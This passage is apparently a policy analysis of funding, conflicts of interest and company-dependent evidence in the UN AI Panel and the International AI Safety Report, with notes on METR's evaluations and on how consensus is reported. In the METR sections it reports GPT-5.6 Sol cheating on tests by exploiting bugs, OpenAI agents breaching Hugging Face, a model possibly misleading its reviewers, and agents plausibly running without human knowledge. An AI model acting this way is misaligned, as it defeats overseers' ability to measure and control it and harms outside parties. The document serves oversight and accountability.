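The UN Panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues add that the report does not separate money from help in kind. Naming the donors satisfies the resolution's transparency clause only if the clause is read narrowly, because a contribution also includes the sum or service given.

A donor's influence depends on the missing details, namely its share of the budget and the conditions on its money. If the Omidyar fund supplied 5% of the Panel's budget, to use an invented number, the members might have to cancel a meeting if it withdrew. If it supplied 60%, they might have to stop work, so they would have a strong reason not to offend it. A donor who pays only for the travel of members from poorer countries has little influence over the findings, but one who pays only for a brief on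 a subject of its choice has influenced the agenda, even if it never sees a draft.

Each of the three countries also has at least one national among the members. Yutaka Matsuo of Japan chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese Cabinet Office, so he advises a government that helps to pay for the Panel. Spain co-led the negotiations that created the Panel, and the members held their first meeting in person in Madrid. None of this is improper, since governments that care about a project tend to help negotiate it, nominate people for it and fund it. Without itemised figures, readers cannot tell whether Spain contributed money, hosted the meeting or did both.

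The Omidyar name raises a question about commercial interests because Omidyar Network announced in April 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation (Omidyar Network, 2024). The purchase came to just under 50,000 shares, which had become available through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network said it hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect the company's safety priorities, even with a small stake.

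Anyone who owns Anthropic shares has a financial interest in what governments read about Anthropic and its competitors. The announcement does not make clear whether the Omidyar Network Fund, which supports the Panel, holds the shares, or whether anyone in the group still does. The donor could settle both points in a one-line statement. If the group has kept the shares, the interest is real, and the Panel should disclose it next to the donor's name. That interest would not show that the donor had influenced the members, and no public evidence suggests that it has.

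Ahmed made a broader accusation in Byline Times on 25 September 2026. In his headline, he refers to the Panel's ties to "OpenAI and Anthropic funders" and reports that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Members must disclose their conflicts, so the UN could be acknowledging that some had done so without admitting that anything had gone wrong. It would be far more serious if the UN had acknowledged that a donor affected a finding, but Ahmed does not claim this in the headline.

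The Omidyar purchase supports only part of the accusation. An organisation linked to one of the Panel's donors did acquire a stake in Anthropic, but it bought existing shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate, so the purchase is not evidence that it financed Anthropic.

The Safety Report depends more heavily on a single supporter, the UK government, which has agreed to provide the report's secretariat until the participating countries find "a suitable long-term international home". Everyone knows who the main supporter is, which is better than a list of names without amounts, but a single supporter is also harder to replace.

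### Bengio's post at LawZero

Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. The same test applies to him as to Barral or Nickel. LawZero needs donations, which are easier to raise if people believe companies are building AI dangerously. When the UN Panel published its September brief, Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". If governments and donors agree, LawZero's alternative will look more valuable. He therefore has a professional interest in that finding, and a financial one if LawZero pays him.

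Bengio's case differs from that of a company's employee in some ways. LawZero is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders and no share price that a report could affect. He was also warning publicly about these risks before he founded it, so his opinion cannot have come from working there. But LawZero could make that opinion harder to give up, because doing so would now disappoint its staff and donors.

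The Panel's website lists the post, so he has not hidden it. His biography there does not name LawZero's donors. The same questions apply to them as to the Panel's own donors: who they are, how much they give, on what conditions, and whether they own stakes in frontier developers. A donor with shares in an AI company would create a different risk from a donor who wants stricter control of AI, and one donor could create both.

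Full recusal would be a poor remedy for Bengio's conflict of interest, because he is among the most experienced people in the field and loss of control is central to both assessments he leads. The Panel would do better to publish his declaration of interests, including LawZero's donors, and to give a sceptical colleague an equal part in drafting passages that bear on LawZero's work. This arrangement matters more for the Safety Report, where Bengio has the final say over the text.

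### The critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published their critique on 8 July 2026, a week after the Panel's report. They argue that independence distinguishes the Panel from the many interest groups already trying to influence AI policy. In their view, neither the report nor the documents about the Panel's organisation explain how the Panel secures its independence from industry or states.

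The paper calls it unclear whether governments can filter the Panel's findings or whether the members set their own agenda. Public documents answer some of this. The *FAQ* rules out UN approval of the findings, and the resolution lets the members choose the subjects of their briefs. But the paper is right that governments appointed the members and fixed the timetable.

On industry, they object that naming donors does not manage the donors' influence. They point out that the Panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms while taking money from three high-income governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth", and they criticise the Panel's reliance on evidence from developers. They write that the missing details about money and interests are "not evidence of capture", but a reason for itemised disclosure.

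They think the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. They write that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want to know how the Panel ranked its topics, which is a fair request. However, the match is weak evidence of undue influence, because experts on a risk may give it prominence for good scientific reasons, and the report does have sections on human rights and child safety.

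The critique's other objections are disagreements about content, and a panel with no conflicts of interest could have written the passages in question. The critics think the report undervalues existing rules such as the EU's AI Act and may push governments towards improvised measures. Their example is an American export-control directive of June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. They also say the report smooths over disagreement, but they misquote it as saying that nobody endorses every point. The members wrote that nobody "is expected to endorse every single point".

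They make five proposals, the first three for the Panel itself and the last two for governments and the UN Secretariat:

1. Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, including the threshold for consensus.
2. Publish records of how the members reached their conclusions, with meeting summaries, submitted evidence and replies to expert comments.
3. Present competing scientific views where the members disagree, and state how confident they are in each finding.
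4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's amounts and conditions, and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal and attention to balance among authors.
5. Pool or ring-fence donations so that no government's money supports a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The fourth proposal would do the most to address conflicts of interest, because it provides for both disclosure and someone to act on what is disclosed. Members could publish their declarations without waiting for the rest of the proposal. The fifth proposal is a sensible precaution, although nobody has shown that any donor has tied its money to a particular output.

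The second proposal has a drawback that the authors do not discuss. If the Panel published full records of its deliberations, governments and employers could see who had argued for what. A member who works for Meta, or who comes from a country that punishes dissent, may speak more freely in private. The Panel could avoid most of this harm by publishing comments and replies without names.

The authors follow some of their own advice on conflicts of interest. Besides Dignum's seat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, they disclose that their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. The EU grants are relevant because the authors defend the EU's AI Act. Dignum's earlier role could make her protective of the Panel or disappointed by how governments built it. Neither tie determines whether the critique is right, and readers can check most of it against public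 documents.

### Should company scientists be members?

One argument for including company scientists is that they know the most capable models firsthand, since companies train nearly all of them. Someone who has worked on such a model can tell whether a published test is realistic or a proposed safeguard is practical.

Companies also employ qualified people in places where universities have few jobs for them. Of the seven members who hold leading posts at companies, two come from African countries: Tadesse from Ethiopia and Dramé from Cabo Verde. A ban on company employees would have excluded both from a body that governments created partly to give developing countries a voice.

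Access to unpublished information is a fairly weak reason to appoint company employees to the Panel. Employees normally owe their companies confidentiality, so a member from Google DeepMind cannot simply bring secret test results to a meeting. The Panel's mandate is also to assess existing research. Such a member would probably contribute mainly general experience, which former employees and academics who have worked with companies can also supply, though their experience goes out of date quickly.

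On the other side, an employee depends on her company, and that dependence may sway her even if the company gives her no instructions. She may also learn of a damaging conclusion before publication, and the early knowledge would be valuable to her employer even if she never tried to change the conclusion. Her presence also gives critics an easy way to dismiss the report, including findings she had no part in.

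In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise in which large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI would sit on an industry advisory council, and civil society would have its own. Each working group could also include up to three experts with ties to industry. Companies could then supply information without deciding what the main report said. Three people could still dominate a small working group, so the limit would need to depend on the group's size.

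The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), one of the UN agencies that screened the Panel's candidates, openly seats company executives on a separate body, its AI for Good Global Commission. The Commission was due to meet for the first time in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Its members include Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site citing Axios.

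Benioff's interest in Salesforce is obvious without a disclosure form. His seat on a commission of executives gives the company a public voice, and readers can judge what he says accordingly. Savarese, his chief scientist, sits on the UN Panel in a personal capacity, so readers have to trust that he sets aside the company's interests there. He may well do so, but a scientific assessment, unlike a commission of executives, is useful only if readers believe this of its members.

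The resolution already allows the UN Panel to consult outside experts informally, so it could hear from companies without making their employees members. But informal consultation can be less transparent than membership. The Panel's website lists Barral's name and employer, while an informal adviser may not be named anywhere. Making company scientists advisers instead of members would reduce their formal power but could make their influence harder to see.

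A better arrangement would keep some company scientists as members, publish their declarations of interest, and let a committee stop them from drafting or approving passages about their employers or their employers' investments and direct competitors. Such a rule would have applied to at least Tadesse, Barral and Nickel for the brief on the Hugging Face breach. Plenty of the other 37 members could have written the brief, and the three could still have answered technical questions on the record.

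## Dependence on evidence produced or paid for by AI companies

The UN Panel could exclude every company employee and still publish a slanted report. Its members and the Safety Report's writers assess existing research, so even honest authors with no conflicts of interest will reach a skewed conclusion if the research available to them is skewed. Companies affect that research by choosing what their own scientists study, which outside researchers to fund, who may examine their models, and which results to publish.

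Company funding can bias a body of research without bad intent, even if each study is honest. A company may fund academics whose methods happen to produce results it likes, and the literature will then contain more studies of that kind than it otherwise would. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) describes this as bias that arises without fraud or interference.

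The UN Panel's members report that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. That figure measures who builds the models, not who writes the research about them, and outsiders can study many models after release. But for nearly all notable models, a company knows things that outsiders do not, such as how it trained the model and what its internal tests found. The Panel's members also report that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

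*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies' share of the largest AI models had already risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The 96% covers only the largest models, so the lower figure for notable models does not show a decline since 2021.

### What companies study and whom they fund

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of five leading AI companies with that of six American universities. It analysed the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing the model and training it to behave as intended, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The paper also found large gaps in research on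 healthcare, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

This pattern has an ordinary explanation, since a company has to test a model before it can sell it. An assessor who reads this literature will find plenty about laboratory tests and little about how a persuasive chatbot affects its users over a year, and can therefore mistake a little-studied risk for a small one. The UN Panel is probably more exposed to this problem than the Safety Report, because its broader remit includes many of the neglected subjects.

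Companies also fund outside research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, but it does not show how much AI research depends on company money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) estimates this from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data.

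These shares are lower bounds because some authors leave funders out of their acknowledgements and company employees have no grant to acknowledge. The database also lacked papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Even so, companies do not pay for most academic AI research. From 2018 to 2022 they funded about 10% of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%.

Company-funded papers have more influence than their number suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Their figures imply that companies funded a tenth of the papers but about 30% of the highly cited ones. This matters for the Safety Report because, according to Bommasani, its writers judge a source partly by its impact. The extra citations may be deserved, since companies can fund strong researchers and supply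 computing power for ambitious experiments. But an assessor who starts with the best-known papers will read a larger share of company-funded work than the field produces.

Acknowledgements also omit many looser ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for such ties in research on social media, which depends on companies for data much as AI research depends on them for models. They took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for recent funding, employment or collaboration linking each author to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have found such a tie in the text of only 20%.

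Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others, and policy documents cited them more often. Ties were common in research on how users share misinformation but rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies might prefer to see users blamed, but the study cannot show that their money caused the difference. It also counts past co-authorship with a company employee as a tie, which is a much weaker connection than a salary. The preprint is good evidence that journals often fail to disclose ties, and weaker evidence that the ties changed what researchers studied.

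### Who gets to examine the models

Anyone can study an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numerical values that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can usually send questions to a closed model and record the answers, but some methods require access to its internal workings. The United Nations report gives the example of a tool that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Independent researchers can use this tool on a closed model only if the developer gives them this access.

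*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that a company can make a study look transparent and unbiased by following some open-science practices while keeping considerable influence over the findings. The paper also reports that researchers have lost access to technology companies' data in recent years, and claims that most findings about harm from these companies' products remain trade secrets. Outsiders cannot verify that last claim because they have never seen the documents it concerns.

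Companies that grant access attach conditions. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the results before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was about confidential information, and says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice about non-disclosure and approval.

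OpenAI's power to block a conclusion gives it a way to influence the evaluation, though METR's statement is evidence that OpenAI did not use that power in June. An assessor citing the evaluation can reasonably rely on its results, but should not describe it as free of company control.

### What companies publish

Suppose companies run ten safety tests and three produce worrying results. The companies publish all seven reassuring results but only one of the worrying ones. Even if no result is falsified, an assessor who finds every published test and makes no mistakes will see worrying results in one test out of eight (12.5%) rather than three out of ten (30%).

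More testing would not solve the problem. If companies ran 1,000 tests and published in the same proportions, the assessor would find 700 reassuring results and 100 worrying ones. The share of worrying results would still be 12.5%, but the margin of error would be much smaller, so she would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

Knowing how many tests took place would help the assessor. If she knew that there had been ten, she would know that two results were missing and could report that between one and three of the ten were worrying. That range, 10% to 30%, includes the true rate. Medical researchers register drug trials in advance partly for this reason.

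The example does not show that AI companies behave this way. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues include selective publication among the ways companies can skew research. They also identified 249 instances of various forms of corporate influence in 100 news articles, but they state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles are a poor basis for measuring it because journalists seldom report on companies that publish their results in full.

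Medicine has the best measurements of how research findings vary with funding. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. Standard checks on study quality did not explain the difference, so an assessor who excluded badly run studies would still have been left with a set slanted towards favourable findings.

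The parallel with AI is imperfect because the Cochrane reviewers could compare many sponsored and independent studies of similar questions. For an unreleased AI model, the developer's test may be the only one. If outsiders later want to repeat it, the company may have changed or withdrawn the model.

The direction of the bias is also harder to predict than in drug research. A drug company wants its product to look effective and safe, whereas an AI developer wants its model to look safe but may also gain from evidence that it is dangerously capable. Selective publication could therefore understate some risks and exaggerate others.

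Drug companies face outside checks that AI developers mostly do not. The UN Panel's members note that medicines and aircraft are independently assessed, and write that without something similar, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The medical figures support the suspicion that company evidence favours company interests, but they do not justify applying the figure of 1.27 to AI.

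### Scoring choices in an independent test

Independent testers also make choices that affect the results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

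GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
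| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Changing the scoring rule makes the highest estimate about 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time of four to seven months that the UN Panel's members cite, technical progress would take between a year and a half and more than two and a half years to produce the same increase.

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is reasonable for some purpose. An employer who wants a program written as instructed should count cheating as failure. A security official may care more about whether the model can reach a goal by any means, and so might count it as success. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

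METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its usual rule gives the least alarming one, but METR adopted that rule before it tested this model, so there is no reason to think it chose the rule to please OpenAI. The greater danger is that a later summary will give only the figure of 11.3 hours, which would be accurate but would hide most of the uncertainty.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The company's evidence therefore influenced METR's conclusion where METR's own measurement was weakest.

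METR's testers found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents to them, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. They added that they might worry more if a future model behaved better, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Another expert could read the same incidents simply as bad news about the model, so an assessment that cites the evaluation needs to report the observations separately from METR's interpretation.

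### What reviewers could see after the Hugging Face breach

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a report on its agents' breach of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published a separate report the same day. OpenAI had asked them to investigate and had decided which dates they would examine.

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers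 could not access it either.

This is far more than outsiders normally see. The reviewers also checked whether the selection left out important transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Other reviewers could copy this check, and assessors could give more weight to company data that has passed it.

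The amount of access made a large difference. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of the eventual total. After they told OpenAI that the data were incomplete, it invited them back for a third visit and gave them a much larger set. They report that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for granting the extra access, but it could have refused.

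OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and allowed only thirty direct quotations of the models' reasoning, although the reviewers' private report to the company contained more than 100. A statement on the cover says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This safeguard is useful because it lets the reviewers warn readers about an important removal even when they cannot describe it.

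Such terms varied considerably between two of METR's other projects from 2026. METR gave the participating companies no editorial control over its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May.

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Companies' power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Could approve which non-public evidence appeared, with no editorial control |
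| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval, with a legal right to block some conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviews | Could remove non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |

METR took no payment for the August investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credit for OpenAI's models. The reviewers needed AI to search the transcripts because three people could not read them all in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did most of that work. The reviewers warn that it made mistakes, may have been too charitable to the agents, and could even have misled the review team.

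METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the reviewers worried that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, and that they changed the report's emphasis and tone, among other things, after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive conclusions. By their own account, company relations did affect how the report was presented, but this is not evidence that a finding changed.

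The limits on the review's scope may matter more. The reviewers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work. Those questions are central to judging the company's conduct, and the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own report for answers. The reviewers did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

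OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company brought in outside advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. She also found its report less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI did not control that evidence, so assessors can use it to check part of the company's account.

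### When companies publish bad news about themselves

Companies do publish findings that damage them, which is a reasonable objection to this suspicion. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed evidence that its own training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour that contributed to the breach. OpenAI also admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. An outside investigator might have struggled to establish the finding about training, and METR and Redwood had not been asked to look into it.

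According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies that took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR then reached a conclusion unfavorable to such companies, that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

Admissions like these deserve extra weight because they go against the company's interest. They are a reason for assessments not to dismiss company research as a whole, since it includes some of the best evidence available.

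They reveal much less about what remains unpublished. In the example of the ten tests, the companies published one worrying result and left two others unpublished. OpenAI also could not easily have stayed silent. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week the report came out. A company may be less forthcoming about a problem that nobody else has noticed.

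### Making the evidence less dependent on companies

Assessors could start by stating, for each important finding, who employed the researchers, who paid for the work, and who could approve or block the text. The UN Panel and the Safety Report could do this without any company's permission. METR's notes on its own independence are a good model.

Labels cannot reveal results that companies never published, and they are only as reliable as the disclosures behind them. If assessors had labelled the social media papers in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample from the text alone, they would have marked about 80 in every 100 as independent. About 29 of those 80 had ties that the authors should have disclosed. Assessors would need to ask authors directly about their ties, at least for the studies on which a conclusion depends. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recommends that technology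 journalists routinely ask scientists the same question.

Outside access can uncover such results if the company cannot use that access to control the conclusions. Of the three sets of terms in the table, those of the *Frontier Risk Report* are the best for this purpose. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, such as trade secrets or information that would help an attacker, and METR considers reviews for confidential material reasonable. But the company should not be the only judge of what is confidential. A contract could require disputed removals to go to an outside arbiter and guarantee reviewers the right to publish their conclusions even when some evidence has to stay secret.

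Outside researchers also need to be allowed to investigate the right questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine the causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to do the work, but OpenAI did exclude those questions from the August investigation. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more data on how AI systems behave in use, so that they can study problems that develop after release. Developers could anonymise and share such data, though the UN Panel's members note that there is no common standard for analysing it while protecting users' privacy.

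Mandatory reporting is the only one of these remedies that would reliably show how many results are missing. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also call on frontier developers to assess large-scale risks, but largely leave the methods undefined. Companies can therefore comply by producing assessments that can't be compared with one another.

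A more useful rule would require companies to register each major safety test before running it and then report the result to a public body. Officials could see the details, while the public saw only the number of tests and how many gave cause for concern. This is a form of the tiered disclosure that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends. The main drawback is that a company could avoid bad results by testing less or by calling its tests something else, so the rule would need to include a minimum set of tests. Governments would hold the full results, so assessors would need a right to see them without a minister's permission.

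Public funding alone would help less than its supporters might hope. Public and non-profit bodies already fund about half of the papers at leading AI conferences, and a research grant does not give researchers access to a closed model. But once researchers have access, they need money to use it. METR's credit for OpenAI's models came to about $67,000 per day on site, which few university departments could afford. If a public fund had covered this, the reviewers would not have needed free credit from the company they were investigating.

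## How assessments report consensus and disagreement

Experts who have read the same studies can still disagree about a risk, and the people writing an assessment have to decide how to report that. They can describe each view, combine the views into one number, or look for wording that everyone will accept. The last two options are convenient for readers but can hide the disagreement.

### What "consensus" can mean

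Consensus can mean unanimity, broad agreement, or the absence of sustained objection, where nobody opposes a finding strongly enough to stop it. Suppose 33 of the UN Panel's 40 members accepted a finding, four were unsure, and three disagreed but let it pass. The members would have broad agreement and no sustained objection, but not unanimity. If one of the three then refused to give way, only the broad agreement would remain.

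A lack of objections can be poor evidence of agreement. The United States let the UN General Assembly create the Panel "by consensus", then voted against the appointment of its members six months later.

Bommasani defines scientific consensus more strictly, as general agreement among experts that comes from rigorous evidence accumulated over time. A guess that many experts share doesn't meet that definition. Experts can also agree on a method while they disagree about the answer. In his example, the first edition of the Safety Report found a high-level consensus that people should judge openly released AI models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. Experts still disagreed about how large that risk was.

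Averaging experts' opinions can produce a figure that none of them believes, so an average is not a consensus. Negotiated wording is not a consensus either, because it can hide disagreement. An expert who puts a risk at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could both sign a statement that the risk "deserves attention", and readers would not learn how far apart they were. Scientists can negotiate wording among themselves, as government delegates do when they approve an IPCC summary.

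Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at United Nations University, overstates her case in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* when she argues that global technical consensus has to come before any global commitment to protect people from AI. Governments made commitments on AI in the Global Digital Compact a year before they created the Panel. She is more convincing when she asks for assessments that readers can compare from year to year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a policy had reduced a risk. To be comparable, the assessments have to use terms that keep the same meaning.

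### The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales

In the IPCC's fourth assessment, the three working groups still used different terms. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the mitigation group rated the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement, the climate science group mostly gave likelihoods, and the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a common system for the next assessment.

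Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. In the fourth assessment, "agreement" meant how far the published literature concurred, not how far the authors agreed with one another. Authors then use the two ratings to judge their confidence that the finding is valid, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give only those two ratings. They must explain in the chapter how they reached their judgement.

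Where authors can estimate a probability, they may use a second scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence describes how well the evidence supports a finding, and likelihood describes how probable an outcome is. If many good studies found that an outcome had about a 5% chance, authors could have high confidence that it was very unlikely. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we do not know", because a lack of knowledge is a reason to give no probability.

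The likelihood terms are too coarse for some questions about AI. A risk of one in 100 and a risk of one in a million both count as "exceptionally unlikely", but if the outcome were catastrophic, the first would justify far more expensive precautions. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range when authors have enough information to give one. They also encourage authors to describe improbable outcomes that would do great damage.

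They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy they suggest is for each author to write down an estimate before discussion starts. The UN Panel's members could do this with almost no effort, and could publish the spread of estimates without names.

### Why there is no single expert estimate

Suppose three experts put the risk of some AI disaster at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean of their estimates is 20.3% and the median is 10%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds here are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 9.4% (0.104 divided by 1.104).

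A government that had decided to act on any risk above 15% would act on the mean but not on either of the other figures. All three calculations are correct, so whoever chooses the method also chooses whether the government acts. The choice matters even more when one of the experts holds an extreme view:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
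| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

When the most optimistic expert becomes a hundred times more optimistic, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of the odds falls by about three-quarters. The median stays the same in every row. Its stability is an advantage if the extreme expert is eccentric, but a drawback if she has noticed something the others missed. The mean suits a reader who thinks exactly one of the experts is right and has no idea which. Readers seldom know that much, so an assessment should print the separate estimates and the reasons for them beside any pooled figure.

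Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to speed up soon enough to fit six years of advances into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters (skilled generalist forecasters) gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues report both figures rather than the 14% average. They add that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If this refers to the superforecasters, as the context suggests, part of their scepticism is doubt that AI will become that capable. Bengio and colleagues do not give the specialists' figure for the same scenarios, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap this doubt explains.

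### One contested finding from each report

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

The chapter explains much of why experts disagree. Some expect shortages of data or energy, or disappointing returns on investment, while others expect AI to speed up AI research. Four OECD scenarios illustrate the range, and the references identify some of the people who hold each view. But the chapter doesn't report how many experts are on each side or which side the writers find more convincing. The writers acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points" without saying there which ones. The range is also so wide that hardly any outcome could prove it wrong.

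The UN Panel's members treat the same question very differently. Their report's main takeaway on AI science is that the field is advancing towards networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". The members mention shortages of energy and data as obstacles, but they list no possible trajectory in which progress stalls. They cite the Safety Report several times, so they presumably knew that experts disagreed. This passage gives some support to the complaint by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues that the Panel smoothed over disagreement. The members also did not rate their confidence, so readers cannot see how sure they were.

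The members are more open about disagreement in economics, reporting that forecasts "span an order of magnitude". Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) at under 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates put GDP 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

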